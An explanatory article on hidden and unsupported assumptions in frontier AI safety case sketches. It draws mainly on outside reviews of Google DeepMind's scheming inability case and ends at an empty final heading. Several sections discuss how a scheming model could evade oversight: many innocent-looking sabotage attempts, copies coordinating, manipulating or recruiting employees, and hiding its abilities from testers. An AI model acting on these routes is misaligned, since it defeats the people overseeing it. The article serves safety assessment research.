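# Unstated and unsupported assumptions in safety case sketches for frontier AI

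## What is a safety case sketch, and when is an assumption hidden or unsupported?

A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies that run nuclear plants or build aircraft have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers have published outlines of safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such an outline, or sketch, shows how the argument could go, often for a model that does not exist yet. All the sketches rely on assumptions, such as that a set of tests measures the right abilities, or that staff will keep a safeguard switched on. Outside reviewers have found that some of these assumptions are never stated and that others have little support.

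### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence behind those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The main objective usually appears as a top-level claim, the conclusion that the whole case has to establish. The scope, or context, covers who uses the system, for what, and under which conditions.

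An everyday example has all of these parts. Someone bakes a cake for a party where one guest, Anna, is allergic to nuts. The baker's safety case might be as follows.

| Part | In the cake case | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Baked at home on Friday; Anna, whose only allergy is to nuts, eats it on Saturday | |
| Top-level claim | The cake is safe for Anna to eat | The argument |
| Argument | During baking, nuts can get in only with the ingredients or from the equipment, and neither happened | The three claims below |
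| Claim | No ingredient contains nuts | The baker read all six packet labels, and none lists nuts |
| Claim | The labels are accurate | The law obliges makers to declare nuts, and no maker has issued a recall |
| Claim | The bowl and the tin carried no traces of nuts | Nothing |

The illustrative AI case in Buhl and colleagues' paper has the same structure. Its context is a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, where "unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence is test results, expert consultations and reports from people hired to attack the system.

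Most AI sketches use a notation named Claims Arguments Evidence. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) explain its two main moves in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, as the baker does with ingredients and equipment. Substitution swaps a claim about one thing for a claim about a similar thing that is easier to check. For example, a developer who wants to show that a model is bad at finding security holes in software might show that it fails a set of test tasks. Decomposition assumes that the narrower claims cover everything that matters, and substitution assumes that the tests resemble the real situation. Goemans and colleagues write down each assumption as a "side-claim" attached to the argument, so that a reader can see it and ask for evidence.

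A defeater is a specific reason for doubt that, if it holds, breaks a claim or a step of the argument, such as "The baker made almond biscuits in the same tin on Thursday." *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a widely used method for writing and examining safety cases, treats confidence in a claim as always conditional on such doubts and on missing assumptions. It therefore records the defeaters, and the response to each, in the case itself.

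### How the method reached AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in the British nuclear industry to 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s prompted the change to safety cases, after critics objected that the rules did not push developers to think through the safety of their systems as a whole. The defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicle industries adopted safety cases later. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

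*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sets out how a developer could make such a case for advanced AI, and distinguishes four types of argument. An inability argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm, even without safeguards. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the model from causing the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and move to the other types, in this order, as models became more capable.

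Their standard inability argument begins with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe, then designs proxy tasks. A model that can't do these tasks should also be unable to carry out the listed strategies. The model fails the tasks even after being trained on them. To conclude from this that the model can't cause a catastrophe, one must assume that the training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it, and that the red team is roughly as good as real users at thinking up harmful strategies. Clymer and colleagues single out this last assumption as hard to justify, because no red team will think of everything.

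The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, took up the idea in August 2024. AISI reasoned that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, which could not yet cause the most serious harms, but that stronger models would need other arguments. Nobody could write a full safety case for those stronger models yet, so AISI proposed writing sketches well before full cases were needed. It acknowledged that anyone writing a safety case at that stage would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody had run.

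Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, think the AI authors adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only one step. The AI sketches mostly start from a finished model and argue that nobody can find anything wrong with it. If that criticism is right, the sketches depend heavily on their tests and on whatever the authors assume about those tests.

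### The main sketches

Several of the sketches concern scheming. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define it as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, that is, goals that differ from those its developers intended. Such a system hides its aims while people are watching and acts on them when it is unlikely to be caught. The main published sketches, with the conclusion each is built to reach, are these:

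- The illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues (October 2024): a current model is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.
- The cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues (November 2024): a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because it is too weak at hacking to raise attackers to a higher level of skill.
- The scheming sketch by Balesni and colleagues (November 2024): a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming, because it cannot scheme, or could do no great harm by it, or would run into control measures.
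- *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* by Anthropic (November 2024): near-future models capable of sabotage pose no serious risk from misaligned goals. ASL-4 is a level on the company's own scale of risk.
- Google DeepMind's scheming inability case, by Phuong and colleagues (2025): the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm through scheming.
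- The misuse case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (May 2025): safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant below a set level, although the bare model could help someone do large-scale harm.
- The debate sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (May 2025): an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage the work, because its developers trained it to be honest by having it debate another AI system.

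These documents differ in how much weight their authors put on them. Buhl and colleagues said they did not claim that their 2024 illustration would be sound. Google DeepMind's case concerns a real, named model and has received the most detailed outside review of any of them, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had published it as exploratory research. A gap that would be alarming in a case used to make a release decision may be acceptable in exploratory research.

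Anthropic has since assessed real models, not just hypothetical ones. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had in use in summer 2025 and put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". A risk report like this is a developer's published argument about a particular released model. It is less formal than a full safety case but depends on assumptions in the same way.

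### Supported, unsupported and unstated assumptions

In the cake case, the baker has both stated and supported the assumption that the labels are accurate. A factory can make a mistake, so the evidence is not proof, but it is relevant and a reader can check it.

The baker's claim that the bowl and tin are clean is an unsupported assumption, because the baker has written it down but given no evidence for it. The table's argument also depends on an unstated assumption, that nobody adds anything to the cake after baking. The argument ends when the cake comes out of the oven, but Anna eats the cake a day later. If the host sprinkles praline on top in the meantime, Anna can still fall ill even if every line of the table is true.

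Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found AI counterparts of both faults in Google DeepMind's case. One premise is that human employees under the company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues labelled the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion, which they judged closer to an intuitive analogy than to evidence, so the premise is unsupported. The reviewers also could not establish what system the case was about. The "AI model" might be the language model alone, or it might include its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it act in several steps. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Test results carry over only if the tested system is close enough to the one in use, so the argument depends on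 answers to these questions that the case does not state.

An assumption can be stated and still be unsupported. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues state many of their assumptions as numbered claims, such as that the harmful requests in the tests represent what real users would ask for, and that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. This helps reviewers, who can challenge each claim by number, but a developer using the outline would still have to find the evidence. The debate sketch is more candid and names assumptions that depend on unsolved research problems. These are also unsupported, but that is hardly a fault in a paper written to show which research is missing.

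Support also comes in degrees, and the same evidence can be adequate for a narrow claim but not for the wider one that the argument needs. For example, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's test results moderately confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on the company's stealth tasks, but only weakly confirm that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment.

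### Which assumptions carry the load

Every argument leaves many things unsaid, and most of them do not matter. An assumption is load-bearing if the conclusion would no longer follow were the assumption false. If the packet labels are wrong, the baker can no longer conclude that the cake is free of nuts, so the accuracy of the labels is a load-bearing assumption. The assumption that the baking took place on Friday is not load-bearing, because the conclusion would still follow if it took place on Thursday. The test works equally well on unstated assumptions once someone has thought of them.

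How much a safety case depends on an assumption depends on how the argument is structured. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm through scheming. Stealth is the ability to act against its overseers' wishes without being noticed. Situational awareness is knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge. They then argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If the model has stealth but lacks situational awareness, their conclusion still follows. But if severe harm requires neither ability, a model could lack both and still be dangerous, and testing for them would not show whether it is safe. The conclusion therefore depends more on the premise about what harm requires than on either set of test results alone.

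An assumption can also become less critical when a safety case adds another line of defence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a case that takes the inability argument from Google DeepMind and adds control measures and other safeguards. Many of the defeaters the paper lists would defeat the inability argument on its own, but they weaken the combined case less because it can still rely on its safeguards.

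The test also has a numerical version. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents an opinion about each assumption as three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Its example sets a single assumption first to full belief, then to 0.6 belief, 0.3 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and finally to total disbelief, and recalculates confidence in the top-level claim each time. That confidence falls as confidence in the assumption falls. The size of the drop indicates how much the claim depends on the assumption, whereas the simple test gives only a yes or a no.

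### How small doubts add up

Suppose an argument needs five assumptions, all of them load-bearing, each 90% likely to be true and each independent of the others. The chance that all five are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. Five assumptions that each look fairly safe leave an argument only a little better than a coin toss.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked backwards from the conclusion of one part of the cyber inability template. To be 95% confident in that conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of the part's seven components, and they doubted that anyone could reach such figures for judgements about uncertain future events. A complete safety case has many more components.

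The independence matters because the chance that all five assumptions hold can be as high as 90% if they tend to fail together, but drops to 50% if they never do. Real assumptions often share a cause of failure. In the case that reuses Google DeepMind's argument, one recorded defeater is that two of the inability claims rest on the same proxy-task testing method. If that method gives misleading results, both claims lose their support.

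Multiple arguments for the same conclusion strengthen a safety case if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a 59% chance of having all their assumptions true, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them does. This is the reasoning behind the debate sketch's suggestion that a combination of flawed but independent arguments might make a decent case. However, after six months of work on Anthropic's risk report, Bowman (2025) reported in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the three usual kinds of argument, from capability, alignment and control, had proved inadequate for today's models.

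The 59% is the chance that all the argument's assumptions hold, and the system may be safer than that. An assumption can fail while the system stays safe, just as the tin may have held almond biscuits on Thursday and left no trace in the cake. But the argument then no longer gives a reason to believe the system is safe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare a safety case to a weather forecast, and distinguish the forecast of sun from the forecaster's record of being right. A forecaster can reason badly and still get a sunny day. If a system would stay safe in half of the situations where some assumption fails, its chance of being safe is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 80%. But the safety case doesn't establish that "half", so somebody would have to argue for it separately. Buhl and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, put the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone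 makes a convincing argument that it is safe. If an assumption that the argument depends on fails, a decision-maker has to go back to treating the system as unsafe, whether or not it is.

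## Who has reviewed the sketches, and how do reviewers find assumptions?

People who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed, so they are poor judges of what it leaves out. Outsiders have examined the sketches in three main ways. In April 2026, a team published a claim-by-claim review of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case. A year earlier, Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the same method to part of the cyber inability template and drew up a checklist of doubts to look for. Feakins and colleagues compared the sketch literature as a whole with how safety engineers work.

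### Assurance 2.0

The first two of these works use Assurance 2.0, which has three stages. The developer first builds a positive case, in which evidence supports the top-level claim through logical steps. Challengers then build a negative case by collecting defeaters, and the developer tries to answer them. If any doubts remain, someone has to assess the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision.

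The positive case already brings some assumptions to light, because the author has to write down every side-claim that a step needs.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare the negative case to the prosecution in a criminal trial. The defence lawyer and prosecutor are biased in opposite directions, so their argument can produce a fair verdict. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose that the developer's own team look for weaknesses first, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues from outside the team then do the same, followed by people from outside the company, and the team revises the case after each round. As evidence that outsiders help, the paper cites a review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

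That is a single anecdote, and safety engineers have not agreed on Assurance 2.0 as a standard. The same paper cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence in a safety case.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. The paper lists seven authors, six of them from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. One of these six, Robin Bloomfield, also co-authored Assurance 2.0. The team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing, but some members had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the case's first author, clarified the top-level claim before the project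 began, and the company could comment on a draft near the end.

After some preparatory reading on safety cases, each member read Google DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts, so that members would not influence one another. This step took little effort, but many of the problems in the final review were already on the pooled lists. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. When the team went back to the lists at the end, they found four significant points that the later steps had not developed. One was that the case addresses whether a model can scheme but not whether it is inclined to. Another was that it treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model may have it in part.

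The team then checked the scope of the case by comparing its diagram with its text. The diagram's top-level claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the text mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, which is narrower. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The top-level claim does not mention oversight, so someone who read only that claim would not know how much the case depends on oversight.

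The case did not describe the deployed system in enough detail, so the reviewers drew up their own model of it. It has eleven components, including the language model, its memory, the tools it can use, the software that monitors it, and the people who set its tasks and approve its work. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind's tests cover only the language model.

Next they brainstormed risk pathways, meaning routes by which a model inside the company could cause severe harm, and worked out four in detail:

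- A misaligned model quietly weakens the company's safeguards, and a later model exploits the weakness.
- Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to control them.
- A misaligned model causes the harm directly.
- An employee gives a model too much access by mistake, and it causes harm that nobody intended.

For each pathway, the team asked which abilities the model would need and compared them with the abilities in Google DeepMind's argument. This tests whether the developer's list of dangers is complete, which a reader cannot do by checking only the stated claims.

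Two members then searched every point of the argument for defeaters, each taking one branch and afterwards criticising the other's work. They published a list of 20 defeaters and credited Google DeepMind with having already noted ten of them. For those ten, the reviewers contributed by insisting on an answer. Google DeepMind had called its own defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future, and it neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

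One of the new defeaters shows how the search can expose an unstated assumption. Google DeepMind claims that its stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real-world scheming would require, and it attaches its evidence directly to that claim. The reviewers wanted an argument for why a model that does badly on these tasks would also lack stealth when deployed. That inference depends on the assumption that any stealth in the deployed system comes from the language model itself.

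The eleven-part model makes this assumption doubtful. A scaffold can string together actions such as reading a file, calling another program and changing a setting. Even if no single action sets off an alarm, together they may do something harmful that nobody notices. The argument depends on the assumption, because without it poor scores for the language model do not show that the deployed system lacks stealth. The reviewers suggest that Google DeepMind either test the whole system or limit its claim to what it tested.

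Two members weighed the evidence by asking whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. In an invented example, 90% of models without stealth would fail a long task, but so would 80% of models with stealth, because the task also requires planning. A failure would then multiply the odds that a model lacks stealth by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.13. The reviewers considered such figures too subjective to publish, so they used verbal ratings, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The two members valued the exercise because it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but reported that its results were not directly useful.

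In the last step, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is an argument that a safety case fails to establish its conclusion, and it need not show that any harm will occur. The three are objections to the case's reliance on test results, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product alone. The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of them but left the diagrams out of the paper to save space, so readers cannot examine the counter-cases as closely as the reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument.

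### A checklist of doubts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues wrote their checklist for developers who argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. It has 19 items in four groups.

| Group | Items | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning | 4 | A test cited to show inability was itself designed on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability |
| Uncertainty about the future | 6 | An attacker has AI tools that nobody outside knows about |
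| Completeness | 3 | Two safety cases make assumptions that cannot both be true |
| Cognitive biases | 6 | The developer picked an unusually hard test task, so the model failed |

Some checklist items are easy to apply. For example, a reviewer can check whether "uplift", the help that a model gives an attacker, means the same thing at the top of the argument as at the bottom. Judging whether a developer has dealt with "Black Swan Events", extreme events that hardly anyone expects, is much harder. The checklist's illustrative examples show how to use it, but not how many faults it would catch in practice.

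The paper also uses 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to estimate how likely the cyber template's own defeaters are to hold. The simulated experts gave probabilities over several rounds. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, so close together that they are little help to a developer deciding which doubt matters most. The eighth, at 19%, was for the possibility that a scheming model could hide its abilities even from testers who fine-tune it (train it further on the task). On 100 ordinary forecasting questions, the method was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, but it gave less extreme probabilities.

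### The York appraisal and a missing argument

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, appraise 13 documents. These include the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and every main sketch described in the previous section except Google DeepMind's scheming case. The reviewers compare the literature with established practice in safety engineering, and do not go through any single argument claim by claim. They then draw up an example argument that covers a model's development and its use after release, as well as the decision to deploy it.

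The cyber inability template includes the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike any known kind. Goemans and colleagues support this claim with three pieces of evidence: the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the system offline quickly. One of Feakins and colleagues' complaints is that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument for why the evidence establishes it.

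This objection is about more than notation, even though Goemans and colleagues explain in prose what each piece of evidence is for. A developer could have all three pieces in place and still release a system that enables a new kind of attack. The developer would then notice the attack and respond to it, but the system would still have posed a risk.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues had already written out a possible argument for this claim, with made-up figures. In it, the developer detects a new type of attack and takes the system offline within seven days, and the attack does no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. Writing the argument out exposes two assumptions.

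The seven days are the sum of the times for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. That total is correct only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. If managers take a few days to decide on the shutdown, the developer misses the deadline even if every activity takes no longer than planned. The paper therefore adds a side-claim that there is no delay between activities. The $1 billion limit comes from the record of past attacks, so it holds only if attacks that use AI do no more damage in a week than earlier ones did.

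Goemans and colleagues had recorded two related defeaters, that harm might come faster than the developer can respond and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut a system down. But the York complaint concerns substance as well as form, because without the argument a reader cannot see which step each defeater would break.

### How much weight the reviews can bear

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case judged it as the basis for a decision to deploy a model, although its purpose was unclear. The company's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it was used to support deployment, but the company's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 purposes the company might have had for the case, from supporting a deployment decision to preventing regulation. Following the advice of the safety engineer Nancy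 Leveson, they also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

Some of their findings depend on this choice of standard. They fault the case for lacking a classification of how critical the system is and a formal hazard log (a register of what could go wrong). It is reasonable to require both before a release, but few people would require them of a research paper. The company may also have these documents but not have published them. The unstated assumption about stealth is a gap by either standard, because the conclusion does not follow without it. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit about its argument and attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

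The cyber template has a similar defence, since it is described as a proof of concept and states that it does not guarantee safety. This defence is weaker against the York complaint. A template is meant to show how an argument should go, so a missing step is a fair criticism even if nobody has relied on the template to release a model.

The reviewers also had to define "severe harm" themselves, because Google DeepMind's case does not. In another paper, the company describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers chose a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. They based this on New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety, and on the risk scale of Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

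The definition is reasonable, but under it a faulty software update that costs businesses $2 billion is a severe harm, and Google DeepMind might well disagree. A lower threshold makes it easier to find severe harms that a model could cause without being very good at scheming. The dispute may therefore be partly about what the top-level claim means, not just whether it is true.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare their review to a trial, and by that standard it is also incomplete. Opposing biases can correct each other only if both sides speak, and the published review contains the criticism of the safety case but no reply from its defenders. The reviewers describe their work as one round of a longer exchange. They write that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending much of their time reconstructing it.

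Few people have done this kind of work. The closest related work identified in the April 2026 review was a pair of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Stephen Barrett is the lead author of the checklist paper, the April review, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). The August paper is about a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. It focuses on the danger of scheming partly because Google DeepMind's case and the April review were already available, so if the review misread the case, the later paper could easily repeat the mistake. Bloomfield co-wrote the April and August papers, and Goemans and colleagues thank him for feedback on their template.

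Feakins and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote any of these papers, also find missing arguments and too much reliance on tests of the finished model. Their agreement is stronger evidence than another paper from the same group would be. But it is not fully independent, because they too judge the sketches by the customs of safety engineering, some of which may not suit AI. They themselves expect many of the field's quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier models.

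## Are the capabilities being tested really necessary for severe harm?

Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

The test results support only statement 2. Statement 1, the necessity premise, needs support of its own. How much damage an error in it does depends on what severe harm really requires:

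| What severe harm requires | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Both abilities | The model lacks either one |
| Situational awareness but not stealth | The model lacks situational awareness |
| Stealth but not situational awareness | The model lacks stealth |
| One of the two, no matter which | The model lacks both |
| Neither | Lack of these abilities proves nothing |

The table also shows a strength of the argument. Even if harm does not require stealth, the conclusion can still hold if harm requires situational awareness and the model lacks it.

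*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes two defeaters that together amount to the fourth row. A stealthy model without situational awareness might do harm if its instructions happen to contain the information it needs. A model that understands its situation but is bad at hiding might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or do harm openly with their approval. The reviewers therefore recommend arguing that the model lacks both abilities. Google DeepMind tested for both, so it could make this stronger claim without designing new tests, but both sets of results would then have to be convincing.

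Neither example is decisive. A model that learns about its situation from its instructions and acts on that knowledge still has situational awareness. That example casts more doubt on statement 2, because a test without those instructions would miss the ability. In the other example, the model does harm openly and with the approval of staff, so it is not scheming.

The necessity premise also depends on the level of capability it specifies. A model plausibly needs at least basic situational awareness to do serious harm on purpose, but a developer who relies on this has to show that its model lacks even that basic level. For stealth, Google DeepMind set a high threshold. It is fairly easy to show that a model is less stealthy than the best humans, but much harder to show that severe harm requires that much stealth. If an average employee's level of stealth were enough, a model could fall well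 short of the threshold and still be dangerous.

### Where the stealth threshold comes from

The threshold comes from a comparison with employees. According to the reviewers, Phuong and colleagues write that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. They infer that an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees. Their diagram uses the stronger premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm at all.

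The reviewers identify three assumptions in this comparison:

- Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop employees from causing severe harm.
- Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees.
- AI agents resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight.

The case describes default oversight only in abstract terms, without specifying who reviews the model's work, who can block its actions or how quickly anyone could shut it down. These details matter because a model needs less stealth when oversight is weaker, and none if nobody is watching.

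The "inability" in Google DeepMind's case therefore depends partly on oversight inside Google to prevent harm. For this reason, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concludes that the case is arguably a control argument. A genuine inability argument would have to hold however little oversight there was. The difference matters to customers, who get the model but not Google's internal oversight.

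### Three failures of ordinary oversight

To test the first assumption, the reviewers looked for people who had caused severe harm despite ordinary oversight. They cite three incidents.

CrowdStrike makes security software for companies. In February 2024 it released a feature in which one part of the software expected 21 inputs but another supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests accepted any value for the last input, so they did not expose the mismatch. On 19 July an update made the software read the missing input for the first time, which crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.

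Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software installation on its share-trading system. The SEC (2013), the US financial regulator, found that the new code had triggered a function that had been defective since 2005. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012, the system sent more than 4 million orders when it had only 212 to fill. Staff had received 97 automated emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm did not act on them that day.

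The third incident was deliberate. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, secretly took enormous unauthorised positions, and the bank lost €4.9 billion when it unwound them in January 2008. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal investigation report, counts more than 1,000 fictitious trades and other false entries since 2005, as well as seven forged emails. His activities triggered 93 alerts that the bank's control staff did not properly follow up, according to the Risk.net news article *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*.

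The reviewers' definition of severe harm starts at $1 billion for financial losses, so it includes the CrowdStrike outage and the Société Générale fraud but not Knight Capital's loss. If either of the larger incidents counts, the premise in Google DeepMind's diagram is false as written. The version in the text is harder to refute because it concerns sabotage and takeovers, while the staff at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital made mistakes.

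Accidents are still relevant to scheming, because a test examines the software, not its author's intentions. If someone at CrowdStrike had introduced the same fault on purpose, the same tests would have missed it, and the saboteur would not have needed to forge records or switch off an alarm.

However, the outage is also a poor guide to what a saboteur could achieve reliably. Software companies make huge numbers of changes, and we hear about the very few that pass every check and cause billions of dollars in damage. A saboteur would have to know in advance which fault would succeed, or keep trying without arousing suspicion, and both take skill.

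The Société Générale case is the closest to scheming, and it fits the reviewers' argument less well than they suggest. They group it with the other two as a failure of oversight that did not involve "top-human covert behaviour". But Kerviel cancelled fictitious trades before anyone had to confirm them, and he varied his methods so that he rarely had to deal with the same control staff. *Mission Green* lists his concealment techniques first among the reasons those staff missed the fraud. He also knew which checks the bank ran and when, which is roughly the human equivalent of situational awareness. This was the only one of the three incidents in which someone acted covertly, and it somewhat supports the idea that such harm requires both covert behaviour and situational awareness.

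The Kerviel case gives much less support to the "top human-level" threshold, because although Kerviel was clearly good at hiding his fraud, the people he hid it from were not looking very hard. Société Générale found that his manager could have detected the fraud by regularly checking two standard systems, and that Kerviel had no direct manager for two and a half months in early 2007. Control staff mostly followed their procedures, but the bank had no check on cancelled or modified trades.

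Three incidents chosen because oversight failed also cannot show how often oversight works. To support its premise, Google DeepMind would need something like a record of attempted sabotage that includes how many attempts ordinary oversight stopped.

### How AI agents differ from employees

Phuong and colleagues themselves doubt that AI agents are enough like employees. Half of the ten defeaters that the reviewers credit to them concern this comparison:

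- A model may have a superhuman ability, for instance in coding, that lets it do harm in ways its overseers do not understand.
- It may act faster than its overseers can respond.
- It may have more opportunities to cause harm than a person has, and therefore need less stealth.
- The company may check its work less carefully than that of employees, for example because there is too much AI-written code to review.
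- The company may have financial reasons to keep oversight light.

Phuong and colleagues questioned whether an AI would be as easy to control as a person, but took it for granted that companies can control their employees.

An invented example shows how extra opportunities can make up for a lack of stealth. Suppose that each harmful change to a company's software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing review and causing severe harm, independently of the others. Suppose also that reviewers take every failed attempt for an honest mistake. A human saboteur who makes 50 attempts has a

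1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%

chance of succeeding at least once. For an AI agent that makes 5,000 attempts, the chance is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99%,

even though the agent hides each change no better than the person does.

Now suppose that reviewers recognise 1 in 100 attempts as sabotage and shut the agent down when they do. The chance that the agent succeeds before they catch it is then at most

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%,

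however many attempts it makes. A large number of attempts can replace stealth only if the failures look innocent. An AI agent that writes a lot of code and makes many honest mistakes might have this advantage, but whether it does is a question about a particular company's reviewers.

The reviewers add that copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they may all fail in the same way at the same time. Each copy might have access to only a small part of a company's systems, but together the copies might have almost as much access as an administrator. If they could coordinate, they would be quite unlike the lone employee that most oversight is designed to catch. The reviewers do not claim that today's models can coordinate in this way, but they recommend that developers test for it.

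The overseers may trust a computer's output too readily, stop paying attention after too many false alarms, or misunderstand what an agent can access. The review's evidence that these weaknesses matter is a Google DeepMind test of whether models can influence people's decisions. The models swayed the decision 35–56% of the time without detection.

That rate is high but difficult to apply to a real company. The same reviewers rate this test as weak evidence about stealth, because a model might do well in it by being persuasive or because the person was short of time. The cause matters less for oversight, since people failed to notice the influence either way. But a swayed decision in an experiment falls far short of severe harm, and in a company other people might check the decision before anyone acted on it.

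A model might also work with an employee instead of against all of them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* compared its own safety case with British government guidance on human insiders and found that it had not considered this possibility. An AI could manipulate an employee, or help a malicious employee do things they lacked the skill to do alone. A model that is bad at hiding its actions could then rely on the employee to hide them.

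Some differences make AI easier to oversee than employees. A company can record everything an agent does and run automatic checks on each of its changes, while few employees would accept such close supervision. The comparison with employees could therefore underestimate what good oversight of AI can achieve. However, Google DeepMind does not specify in its safety case that it will use such measures, so they cannot count as support for the case.

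### The evidence on situational awareness

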